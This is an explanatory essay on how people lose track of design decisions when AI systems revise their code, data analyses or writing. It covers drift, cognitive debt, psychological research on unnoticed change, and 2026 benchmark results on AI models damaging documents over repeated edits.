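# How people lose track of their own design decisions when they work with AI

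## Design decisions and what it means to lose track of them

People who write, program or do research with AI systems mostly work by asking for a change, looking at the result, and asking for another. Each round involves choices. The ones that later work depends on are design decisions, such as how a study defines a variable, what an essay claims, or how a program divides into parts. After enough rounds, a project can depend on design decisions that nobody remembers making. Programmers described a version of this problem in the 1980s, and it has drawn new attention since 2025, when some people began to accept AI-written code without reading it.

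### An invented example

In an invented example, a researcher has the usage records of a language-learning app and wants to know who gives up. She defines "dropout" as 30 days without a login. This is a design decision because the dropout rate, the comparison between age groups and the main claim of her paper all depend on it. She works with a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands in a software project. At the start, the agent puts the definition in one file, and every other script reads it from there.

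A few requests later, she asks the agent to include people who mostly use the app on their phones. The phone version rarely requires a login, so the agent switches from logins to any recorded activity, and the main analysis now counts someone as a dropout after 30 days without activity. Then a funder wants monthly tables, and the agent writes a new script that counts anyone with no login in a given calendar month as a dropout. Near the end, she asks a chatbot to shorten her methods section, and the new version describes dropouts as participants who "stopped using the app before the study ended". After a dozen revisions, the code, the tables and the text each define dropouts differently, and none of the three definitions matches her own.

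The definitions classify some users differently. If a user logs in on 2 March and does nothing more until 20 April, the main analysis counts him as a dropout because he was away for 49 days. The tables don't, because he was active in both March and April, and neither does the definition in the text, because he came back. Another user, who is inactive from 28 May to 5 July, is a dropout in the main analysis and in the June table, but not by the definition in the text.

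Each of the three new definitions is an implicit decision, a design decision that the AI system makes while carrying out a request and that nobody states or reviews as a decision. Some implicit decisions are hard to avoid. The agent could not have built monthly tables without deciding, or asking, what it means to drop out in a month. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar scenario. A man building a website for managing conference papers asks a planning agent to restrict who can see what. The agent's plan hides reviewers' names from authors, which makes the reviewing single-blind. He wanted authors' names hidden from reviewers too, but the choice is deep in a long document and accepting the plan is easiest, so he never realises there was a choice. For their own tool, Kasibatla and colleagues limit "decision" to a choice about a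 feature's behaviour that a user can grasp at a glance and a test can check. The wider sense used here also includes the thesis of an essay and the structure of a program.

That structure, the program's architecture, consists of its main parts, how they depend on each other, and the rules that keep them separate. One rule in the dropout project was that every script reads the definition from a single file. The table script broke this rule by using its own definition, so later corrections to the original file would not reach the tables. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an argument by Konrad and colleagues that coding agents now make architectural decisions that nobody reviews.

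Drift is how far a project has moved from its original design decisions over many accepted revisions. The word has an older, narrower meaning in software engineering. In *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, Perry and Wolf (1992) distinguished architectural erosion, which comes from violating the architecture (they compare it to removing load-bearing walls), from architectural drift, which comes from insensitivity to it. Drift in their sense seldom causes a disaster by itself, but it makes the architecture less clear and therefore easier to violate later. The broader sense covers both erosion and drift, as well as departures from definitions and claims that have nothing to do with program structure.

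The researcher could have seen most of this happen. Coding tools can produce a diff, a display of the lines added and removed between two versions of a file, and the switch from logins to activity would have appeared there as a line or two. The tool's settings determine whether she has to look. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a manual mode in which the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files. It also describes an "accept edits" mode, in which the agent approves a listed set of file operations itself. Auto-accept means letting an AI system's changes take effect without approving each one. A person can still open the diff afterwards, but the agent doesn't wait for them to do so before continuing.

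### When a changed design is a problem

Changing one's mind is a normal part of design. Peter Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, took for granted that software will be modified, partly because using a program gives people ideas about what else it should do. The researcher might well have looked at the phone data and concluded that activity is a better measure than logins, and this change from the original design would have improved her paper. Drift is a problem only when the person did not know about the change or would have rejected it.

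The second half of that condition needs some care because people approve changes one at a time. She might have found each new definition reasonable on its own but rejected all three if she had seen them side by side, and a series of small changes can add up to a large one. So comparing the first and last versions of a project is not enough to show that someone lost track of a decision. It helps to split the work into requirements, the smallest conditions that someone can check separately, such as "the period is 30 days", "the event is a login" and "the same rule applies everywhere". The number of broken requirements measures how far the project has moved, but finding out whether the person objects to the change requires showing them the old and new versions and asking.

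### Four failures, and what would show each

"Losing track" can mean failing to notice a change, noticing it and accepting it anyway, forgetting who made it, or being unable to explain the result. These problems can occur separately. One person may read every diff closely and still, six months later, remember the agent's ideas as her own. Another may know exactly which script the agent wrote but not how it works. A study that finds one of these problems usually provides little evidence about the others.

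The researcher fails to notice the change if they read the diff for the phone users and don't register that logins have gone. To demonstrate this kind of failure, a study must establish that the meaning changed, that the person had the change in view, and that they did not detect it. The surest way to establish that the meaning changed is to plant the change. The question that tests detection must not reveal it. The study should also include trials with no change, since a participant who objects to everything would otherwise look observant. The extreme case is choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another, and often give reasons for the choice they never made.

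Suppose she notices the calendar-month rule, thinks it slightly off, and accepts it anyway because the tables are due tomorrow. The log would show a proposed change and then an acceptance, just as it would if she hadn't noticed. To tell the two cases apart, a study needs evidence that she noticed before she accepted, such as a remark made while thinking aloud or a question typed to the agent. It also needs to find out why she accepted. She may agree with the change, think it trivial, or assume that the system is more likely to be right, and if she considered the change and agreed with it, there is no failure. Asking her afterwards "did you notice this?" gives weak evidence because the question encourages her to say yes.

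Forgetting who made a change is a failure of source memory, which is memory of where an idea or text came from rather than of the idea itself. For example, when a reviewer asks why the tables are grouped by calendar month, a researcher might defend the rule as her own although the AI system introduced it. A study of this needs a reliable record of who contributed what, a delay, and then a test that mixes the person's contributions with the AI system's and with items that neither produced. It should score recognition and attribution separately, because someone who has forgotten the rule altogether has not misattributed it.

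She may also be unable to explain the result. She knows the agent wrote the table script and remembers approving it, but she cannot work out why its totals disagree with the main analysis. To test for this, a study must ask people to explain the work, predict its behaviour or repair it, and compare the results with those for work they did unaided, because people also lose track of how their own code works. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) makes such a comparison. Participants wrote one short Java method themselves, produced another with the help of a chat model (Qwen3-32B), and only read the task description for a third. The experimenters then planted errors in all three, such as an added 1 or a plus changed to a minus, and measured how many errors each participant found and how fast. They kept this part of the experiment secret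 until the programming was over so that nobody would study the code for it. The third method provides a baseline for how well participants do with code they have not seen before. The experiment is limited as a test of whether people understand design decisions, because a person can spot a wrong sign without knowing why the program is designed as it is, and a single method leaves room for few design decisions.

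### Naur's theory building

The idea that people can lose their understanding of a project while it keeps working goes back at least to Naur, a computer scientist at Copenhagen University. He argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and documentation are by-products. He took "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do a thing and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. According to Naur, a programmer with a theory of a program can explain how each part of the text corresponds to something in the world, say why each part is the way it is, and respond sensibly to a demand for change. These abilities are a fuller standard for "being able to explain the result" than finding errors is.

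His main example was a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. One group wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it for a slightly larger language. The second group had the full annotated text, long written discussions of the design, and access to the first group. Yet in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities the compiler's structure already provided and would have destroyed its simplicity. The first group spotted these problems at once and offered simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

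That is drift, and no AI system was involved. Naur's explanation also fits the dropout project fairly well. He wrote that a modification can usually take many forms, all of them correct judging only by the program's text and behaviour, but only some fit the theory. Only a person who has the theory can tell which ones do. The calendar-month script's behaviour looks correct, since it runs without errors and produces the tables the funder wanted.

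Naur went further and held that nobody could write the theory down, even in principle. He said that a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running, and that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". These claims go well beyond his evidence. He offered two cases, from his own experience or from people with first-hand knowledge, and a philosophical argument that recognising relevant similarities cannot be reduced to rules. The cases support only the more modest conclusion that good documentation failed to convey the design to capable and motivated readers. Even that gives reason to doubt that teams can solve the problem with decision records, which are short dated notes of what a team decided, why, and which alternatives it rejected.

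### Vibe coding

In February 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy described a way of working he called "vibe coding", in which the model writes the code and the person does not read it. Naur's programmers, by contrast, wrote their own patches. In his post, which *Vibe Coding* (Fowler, 2026) reproduces, Karpathy wrote that one should "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change, no longer read diffs, and pasted error messages back to the model without comment. The code grew beyond his usual comprehension, but he thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

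The term soon spread to more careful work. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources and found no agreement on how much checking the practice involves. Its minimum definition requires only that a developer states intent mainly in natural language and that a model writes and revises the code over further turns. Karpathy's stricter sense adds that the developer reads little or none of the code line by line and judges it mainly by what it does when it runs. Fowler would keep the term for the strict sense, and uses "agentic programming" for work in which a model writes all the code but the programmer still reviews it and cares about its structure. A vibe coder in the strict sense has chosen to read little or none of the code, so if he misses a change, that is almost no evidence of whether people who do review the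 code would catch it.

In both senses, the model has to infer what the person meant. Meske, Hermanns and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding as a Reconfiguration of Intent Mediation in Software Development*, describe this as a move from deterministic instruction, where the developer encodes an intention in formal syntax, to probabilistic inference, where the model interprets everyday language. How much the model has to infer varies widely. One of Karpathy's requests, to halve the padding on a sidebar, leaves almost nothing to infer, but "Include the phone users" doesn't specify how to define dropout.

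### Cognitive debt

In February 2026, a year after Karpathy's post, Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, published a blog post on what such speed does to a team's understanding. She called the damage "cognitive debt", a term she described as already gaining traction. In general terms, it means that a person or team loses, over time, their understanding of what their system does and why. LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You're only measuring one* (2026) dates Storey's own first use of the term to a course she taught in October 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called her post the best explanation of the term he had seen.

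The term "cognitive debt" is modeled on technical debt. Oertel and colleagues recount that Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992 to describe how a team that ships immature code moves faster at first but risks slowing almost to a standstill later. Programmers can reduce technical debt by tidying the code, but cognitive debt is in people. Even when an AI system writes clean code that is easy to follow, the team may not know what the program is for or how to change it. Storey diagnosed this problem in a student team that had at first blamed its code. A week after her first post, she defined cognitive debt as the accumulated gap between a system's evolving structure and the team's shared understanding of how and why it works and can be changed.

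Storey's longer article that March, *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), added intent debt, the absence of any written record of goals, constraints and reasons. The dropout project also has intent debt if the researcher never wrote down why she chose 30 days. Storey noted that Kosmyna and colleagues had used "cognitive debt" differently, to mean reduced mental engagement in individuals working with AI. A finding about one essay writer's engagement and a finding about a team's understanding of its software can therefore both be called cognitive debt without supporting each other. In either sense, the term is closest to being unable to explain the result and has little to do with whether anyone noticed the changes as they happened.

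Some of Storey's readers objected that this is just poor engineering, and that clear specifications and rigorous review would prevent it. Storey agreed in principle. But she argued that AI makes structure so easy to produce that it can change faster than a team can form a shared understanding of it, so even disciplined teams must now deliberately hold back. This argument about incentives is plausible, but she offered no measurements to support it. She also allowed that teams may knowingly take on cognitive debt to work faster, and left open how much is acceptable. Others go further and doubt that people need the understanding at all, since managers have always relied on work they could not do themselves.

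*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 practitioner sources co-written by Storey, offers a way to narrow that disagreement. It treats incomplete understanding as harmful only when it falls short of what current or future work requires. Developers have always used libraries they did not fully understand. By this standard, the researcher needs to know whom her scripts count as a dropout, but not how they parse dates.

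## Psychological research on why gradual change goes unnoticed

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that could explain how the researcher in the dropout example ended up with definitions she never chose. Most of the original experiments predate AI writing and coding tools, and their participants looked at things like photographs, faces and jars of pennies. Whether the results apply to someone reviewing an essay or a program has to be judged separately for each mechanism. The evidence also varies widely in quality. For one mechanism, a co-author of the best-known study no longer believes its results.

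### Change blindness

Change blindness is the failure to notice large changes in a scene. In the usual experiment, a person sees a picture, then a brief interruption such as a blank screen, then an altered version of the picture. According to *Change Blindness* (Simons and Ambinder, 2005), the phenomenon suggests that people can encode, retain and compare only a limited amount from one glance to the next. Researchers had long assumed that the interruption was essential, because otherwise the change would catch the eye.

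Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, tested that assumption by making the changes slowly. Participants watched a photograph for 12 seconds while one object faded in or out, then clicked where they thought something had changed. A comparison group saw the original for about 11 seconds, a grey screen for a quarter of a second, and then the altered version. Everyone knew to look for a change. The 11 people who watched the fades found 64% of the changes, and the 13 who saw the grey screen found 57%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 12 people per group, an object changed colour instead. Participants found 41% of the colour changes with the grey screen and 31% when the colour shifted slowly in full view, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049).

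Nine other people who saw the same pictures swapped instantly found 97% of the added or removed objects and 92% of the colour changes, so the changes themselves were easy to see. Two further groups saw only one picture from each pair and guessed what might change. They were right 16% of the time for objects and 20% for colours, so some of the successes in the main experiments were probably luck. If participants who missed a change guessed as well as these groups did, the true detection rate for slow colour changes was only about 14%. The size of the changed area had no measurable effect on detection.

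Simons and colleagues had predicted that slow colour changes would be relatively harder to catch, because a half-faded chimney looks wrong but every shade between two plausible colours looks normal. A document under revision is more like the colour change, since each version can read well on its own. Simons and colleagues also suggested, more speculatively, that people who watch a slow change don't try to memorise the scene because they expect any visible change to grab their attention. One participant in a pilot study realised that waiting for this to happen wasn't working, so she studied the picture at the start of each film, closed her eyes until the end, and compared what she saw with what she remembered.

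How well these findings apply to work with AI depends on how a person reviews changes. Someone who rereads a whole regenerated essay, or clicks through the latest build of an app, has to compare it with their memory of the earlier version. A diff shows them the old and new lines, which is closer to the instant swap that people nearly always caught. But in these experiments a click on the right spot counted as success, and a reviewer can see which line changed without realising that the new line counts different people as dropouts. Projects also change in separate steps over days or weeks, far longer than anyone watched in these experiments. *A novel semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* notes that even in vision research there is little work on gradual change compared with change that happens during a visual interruption.

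Omissions are even harder to notice, because the new version contains nothing to look at. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) describes Glassman's web search for the chance of having twins at different ages. Google's automated answers listed high rates for women over 35 but left out an even higher rate for younger women on the source page. They also left out the fact that all the figures came from fertility treatment. The paper points out that a searcher will fill in the missing rate from their own expectations, possibly without noticing.

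### Choice blindness

Choice blindness is more relevant to design decisions than change blindness because it concerns what people have decided rather than what they see. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed participants pairs of faces and asked which one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on three of the 15 trials used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, according to Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had not made. Wu reports that in later experiments on moral and political attitudes, people caught between a third and a half of the swaps. They may notice more of these swaps because they know their own opinions better than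 they know a stranger's face.

The effect also extends to text, since Wu obtained it by swapping people's preferences between two AI responses.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is really blindness. Wu mentions pupil-size measurements that suggest some participants register a swap without reporting it. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants were given hints about how competent the experimenter was. People reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. This suggests that some participants in the standard experiment notice something wrong but accept the change without saying so, perhaps because they trust the experimenter more than their own memory.

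A person who works with an AI system is in a somewhat different position, because nobody is deliberately deceiving them and the original text usually still exists somewhere. But if people readily give reasons for choices they never made, asking someone to justify a decision is a poor way to find out whether they made it.

### Acceptance of gradual erosion

A person might also see every change and accept the result because it arrived in small steps. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the best-known experiments on this. In the first, 76 participants looked at pictures of jars of pennies and approved or rejected an estimate of the money in each. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%.

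Every jar held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then estimates of about $14 for six. For the other group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14, and both groups saw the same estimates in the last six rounds. In those rounds, the group that saw the gradual rise approved 52% of the estimates, and the group that saw the jump approved 24%. In a second study, with 74 people, participants stopped approving estimates after round 12 and made their own, and they were paid only for those within 10% of the truth. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the other group's $10.23. Gino and Bazerman took this as a sign that the gradual rise had partly changed what people believed, though not enough for them to accept $14 as the true value.

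Even taken at face value, the approvals are ambiguous. Participants earned 4% of any estimate they approved, and faced a 10% chance of a check that would cost them $5 if the estimate was too far off. Approving a false $14 estimate therefore paid 56 cents and carried an expected penalty of 50 cents, so a participant who knew it was false could still expect to gain 6 cents by approving it. The gradual group's approvals also jumped from 26% in round 11 to 61% in round 12. The estimate was practically the same in both rounds, so a failure to notice small steps doesn't explain the jump. Gino and Bazerman ran two more studies to address the problem with the incentives, and concluded that at least part of the effect came from participants not noticing the change.

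More seriously, a direct replication of a representative study did not confirm the original results. Bazerman, who took part in the replication, described the outcome in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report where the data in their joint papers came from. He wrote that he no longer stands by the paper's claims, that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that he never had access to the raw data. According to *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, an article in The Atlantic, Harvard Business School concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four later papers. Gino denies the accusation.

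Studies have produced conflicting results on whether people are more likely to behave unethically themselves when temptation grows gradually. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment by Welsh and colleagues in which 73 students solved maths problems for money. One group's pay per correct answer rose in steps from 25 cents, while another group earned nothing for two rounds and then $2.50 per answer. Gradually increasing temptation led to more unethical choices than a sudden large one, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill*. Nils Köbis and colleagues found the opposite in the four studies of *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017). Their participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came abruptly than when they had started with minor forms. Vice, citing the paper, reports that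 the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher in the abrupt case.

Neither line of research involved reviewing someone else's changes, so neither can replace the failed result. It is still plausible that a reviewer would accept a change split into twelve steps but reject the same change made all at once, but the experiment that seemed to show this is no longer good evidence.

### Shifting baselines

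Sometimes people see the present accurately but miss a gradual change because their standard of comparison has shifted. In a short 1995 essay, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of researchers in his field takes the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal. The stocks shrink over those careers, and the next generation starts from the lower level. Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome. He described a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that kept tangling in his nets in the Kattegat, the sea between Denmark and Sweden. Biologists who began their careers decades later had no reason to think of those waters as full of tuna.

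Pauly was making an argument about his profession and did not test it experimentally. The most direct parallel in a software or research project is a change of staff. A colleague who joins the dropout project in its third month and finds a script that groups people by calendar month will take that grouping as the definition. Something similar happened to Naur's compiler when programmers took it over without advice from its designers.

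It is a further claim that one person can do this alone, by opening the latest version each morning and judging the day's changes against it. Gino and Bazerman borrowed a similar idea, the "induction mechanism", from Tenbrunsel and Messick, in which people judge a new action against past ones, so whatever they accepted last time becomes the benchmark for what comes next. The failed replication doesn't refute this idea, but it removes what seemed to be its main experimental support.

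### Comparing with the last version or with the first

Whether a reviewer notices gradual change can depend on which version she uses as a baseline. For example, suppose she checks a single number in each new version, such as the dropout rate, compares it only with the previous version, and notices any relative change above 5%. If twelve revisions each raise the rate by 4% of its previous value, she notices none of them, although together they multiply it by 1.04¹², or about 1.60, which takes a dropout rate of 25% to about 40%.

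If each revision is equally likely to raise or lower the number by 4%, many of the changes cancel out. After twelve revisions, the number is typically about 14% from where it started (the root-mean-square distance, 4% × √12). So missing changes of the same size can leave a reviewer with a large problem or a fairly modest one, depending on whether the changes tend in one direction.

Now suppose she compares each version with the first one instead. When every change is upward, she notices at the second revision, because 1.04² is about 1.08 and 8% is above her threshold. This method also works well when the directions are random. Half the time, the second revision goes the same way as the first and takes the total change past 5%. If it doesn't, the number is almost back where it started, and the next two revisions give her another even chance of noticing. Twelve revisions make six such pairs,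 so the probability that she never notices is 1 in 64.

The calculation relies on assumptions that real reviewing will often break:

- Her threshold is fixed and sharp. Real attention varies, and if she had even a 10% chance of noticing each 4% change, she would notice at least one of the twelve about 72% of the time. She would still have to wonder about the other eleven.
- In the random case, the direction of each revision is independent of the others. If nine go up and three go down, the total is about 26%, well above the typical figure for random directions. A person who keeps asking for a text to be shorter or more confident could easily push it mostly one way.
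- The change has a size. Switching from logins to any activity is a single step, and there is no sensible way to call it 4%. For decisions like this it makes more sense to count broken requirements. A comparison with the last version shows the one that broke today, and a comparison with the first version shows all those that are still broken.

Comparing with the first version can also make unrequested changes harder to spot, because it shows them along with the changes the reviewer asked for. After a dozen revisions, the changes could cover most of the file, and she might skim them and miss things she would have caught in a short diff. The first version is also a useful baseline only if it contained the decisions she cares about.

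### Automation complacency

A reviewer may also stop paying attention. Research on aircraft and control rooms suggests that people often stop checking a system that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed this in 1993 with a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for faults, and they were supposed to step in when it missed one. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied over time for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the automation, and they did it very well.

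In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. One objection is that "complacency" may be the wrong word. Neville Moray and others pointed out that someone with limited time should check a reliable system less often, and that a missed failure doesn't prove they checked too rarely. To show that they did check too rarely, a study would have to work out how much checking was worth the effort.

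This carries over to AI-assisted work better than most of the other mechanisms, because in both cases a person with other things to do supervises a system that is usually right. The main difference is that an engine fault in a simulator is unambiguous, while whether a changed definition is a fault may depend on what the person wanted. An agent's code can also pass every test with a wrong definition in it, so the person may get no feedback that would make them more careful.

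Even a moderate rate of missed changes can add up over many revisions. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of revisions alter the meaning and the reviewer catches 60% of those. Each revision then has a 4% chance of containing a change of meaning that she misses (0.10 × 0.40). Over 20 revisions, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. If she caught 90% of such changes, the chance would still be about 18%.

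This calculation assumes that revisions are independent and that the odds of a miss are the same each time. Complacency would raise those odds. If her catch rate fell from 60% to 30% for the last ten revisions, the chance of at least one miss would rise to about 68%. Misses might also cluster. In an extreme case, she catches everything in 60% of projects and nothing in the other 40%, perhaps because she is too busy. Only about 35% of projects would then contain a miss, but those would average 2.3 misses, compared with 1.4 when misses are independent. A figure for the average reviewer can therefore hide a minority of projects with far more misses.

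### Source memory and the generation effect

The main theory of how people forget who made a change is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in 1993. According to the framework, people usually have to work out where a memory came from using its features, such as what they saw or heard, when and where it happened, how they felt, and traces of the mental effort involved. When these features don't distinguish one source from another, people fall back on cues such as how familiar the idea seems.

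*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), which also tests source memory with a chatbot, connects this to the generation effect. People remember things they produced themselves better than things they only read. In Slamecka and Graf's classic 1978 demonstration, some participants produced a word from a cue and the word's first letter, such as "fast" from "rapid" and "f", while others read both words. Those who produced the words remembered more of them.

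Zindulka and colleagues report that producing material can worsen people's memory of who produced it when their own material closely resembles someone else's. They cite an experiment by Landau and Marsh (1997), in which participants alternated between solving word puzzles themselves and working with material from another source. The participants later misattributed a large share of the material. Other researchers have found that people who brainstorm in groups sometimes claim each other's ideas without realising it.

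AI-assisted writing seems likely to cause this kind of confusion, because the AI system's suggestions are about the same topic and appear in the same document, and the person often edits them. Programmers could mix up sources even before AI tools. Zindulka and colleagues cite repository studies in which people who program as a sideline often mistook copied code for their own. An agent's work may contain more clues about its source than a shared paragraph does, though. If the researcher asked for monthly tables and got a finished script, having no memory of writing it is a clue that she didn't. She is more likely to be confused about the rule inside the script, since she might remember thinking about months and conclude that the rule was her idea.

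### Fluency

How easy a statement is to read can affect whether people believe it and whether they think it is their own. In 1999, Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true somewhat more often. Zindulka and colleagues cite evidence that people can also mistake the ease of processing a text for a sign that they produced it earlier.

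Some researchers argue that AI collaboration may create especially convincing illusions of authorship because language models produce fluent text. This is a reasonable guess, but it goes beyond the laboratory experiments, in which fluency sways people when some items are easier to process than others. If everything in a document is equally fluent, fluency can't make one sentence seem truer than the next, although it might still make the whole document seem finished. Tidy formatting and sensible variable names could make code seem finished too.

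### How to tell the mechanisms apart

Many of these mechanisms would look the same in a log, as a series of changes the person accepted. They differ in what should make the problem better or worse, and several can operate at once.

| Mechanism | What should happen if it matters | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Change blindness | People miss more changes when they reread a whole new version than when a diff marks the changed lines | They miss as many with the diff |
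| Choice blindness | People who picked one definition defend another as their own choice when they are shown it that way | They object, or their answers show that they noticed and kept quiet |
| Acceptance of gradual erosion | People who can describe the total change still approve it more often after twelve small steps than after one large one | They approve it equally often either way |
| Shifting baselines | People who join late accept a drifted version that the original members reject, and object more once they see the original | Newcomers and original members judge it alike |
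| Source monitoring | People still recognise an idea but credit it to the wrong source, especially after a delay or when the AI system's contributions resemble their own | Mistakes about the source are no more common when the contributions are similar |
| Fluency | Smoother wording with the same content makes people more likely to accept a change or claim it as their own | Only the content makes a difference |
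| Automation complacency | People catch fewer bad changes after a long run of good ones, particularly when they are busy with something else | Their catch rate stays the same whatever the system's record and their workload |

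## Tests of how much AI systems change beyond what was asked

These mechanisms matter only if an AI system changes something that nobody asked it to change. In 2026, several research groups measured how much AI systems do this. Most of their tests had no user, so they don't show whether people notice the changes.

Some of the unrequested changes in these tests are errors and others are choices. If the researcher asks an agent to sort her monthly tables and it loses a row, that is an error. The calendar-month rule was a choice that a reasonable person could defend. Only choices are implicit decisions, but an error can change a decision that someone made, for example by turning 30 days into 3.

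### Edits that should cancel out

In the largest test of document editing, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 language models long series of tasks on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They called the test DELEGATE-52. Judging an edited document normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and writing one for every task would be expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using only edits that a second instruction can reverse. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation, and a run with it can go like this:

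1. The model receives the ledger and splits it into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model merges the files back into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original. A perfect model would return the same ledger, so any difference in content counts as damage.
4. The model starts the next pair of edits from its own result, including any damage.

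A full run has ten of these pairs, or 20 interactions. Most documents came with fewer than ten different pairs, so some pairs repeat. To imitate real work, each session also includes related documents that the model doesn't need.

The scoring has to ignore harmless differences, so Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program for each field. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. A model can write 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g without losing points, but changing 200 g to 800 g can lower the score a lot. A score of 100 means all the content is preserved.

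| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with at least one severe failure | Share of damage from severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% | 86% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% | 86% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% | 81% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% | 96% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. A short test would have been a poor guide to these losses. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two interactions but finished at 48.3 and 64.1.

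Laban and colleagues called a model "ready" for a field if it still scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python was the only field in which most models were ready, with 17 of the 19 meeting the standard. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models did worst with ordinary prose and with documents with little repetition. In the dropout project, this kind of damage would be more likely in the methods section than in the scripts.

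### Damage in large steps

Average scores fall by a few points after each pair of edits, but Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of the total damage to severe failures rather than gradual decay. They define a severe failure as a drop of at least 10 points in a single pair of edits. Their figures for individual models range from 81% to 97%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 62% of runs had no severe failure. Severe failures lowered this model's score by 19.2 points per run on average, but since only 38.1% of its runs had any, those runs must have lost about 50 points each (19.2 ÷ 0.381).

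This is evidence against the idea that documents go wrong only gradually. If Gemini's loss had built up evenly, each pair of edits would have removed about 2% of the content, and a reviewer who notices only changes above 5% would have missed every one. A reviewer who compares each version with the previous one has a much better chance of catching a sudden loss of 10 to 30 points. Still, a large drop in the score may be hard to see on the page, since a ledger, for example, can keep its length and layout while many of its amounts change.

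The better models mostly did this less visible kind of damage. Missing content made up 70–73% of the damage by the two weakest models, but only 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The rest was content that was still there but wrong. Laban and colleagues suggest that people may notice deletions more readily because the document shrinks. That may be true of large deletions, but a single missing fact can be very hard to spot, as Glassman's search about twins showed.

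AI systems weren't reliable at spotting the damage either. When Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to rate how closely edited documents matched the originals, its ratings agreed only moderately with those of the scoring programs. When the edited document and the original were similar in length, the rank correlation was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. Models used as raters tended to rate damaged documents highly because the documents looked much like the originals.

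Several conditions made the damage worse:

- GPT 5.4 finished with a score of 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but only 60 on documents of about 10,000.
- Four GPT models lost another 6 points on average when they had basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code.
- Rotating between different edits did more damage than repeating one pair ten times. For GPT 5.4, the gap was about 20 points. A project in which every request is new is closer to the harder condition.

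The researchers published a clarification because of the attention the results attracted. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* says that DELEGATE-52 is a stress test of delegation with little human checking, and that it doesn't measure overall ability, task success or user satisfaction. It also says that the simple set of tools shouldn't be taken as representative of commercial products, which can add steps to verify the work. It reports a loss of roughly 19–34% for strong models and less than 1% for Python. The argument about extra verification is plausible but unproven, because Microsoft gives no measurements of how much it helps.

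DELEGATE-52 is also limited as evidence about design decisions because each instruction was meant to have one correct result. The models had almost no legitimate choices to make, so the scores mostly reflect errors. A model can also do the first edit badly and still score well if its version is easy to reverse. The 1% loss for Python is therefore weak evidence of what an agent does when someone asks for monthly tables without defining "dropout".

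All of these scores come from models available by March 2026. The score rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, which is 16 months newer, so later models may do considerably better.

### Essays that shift in the same direction

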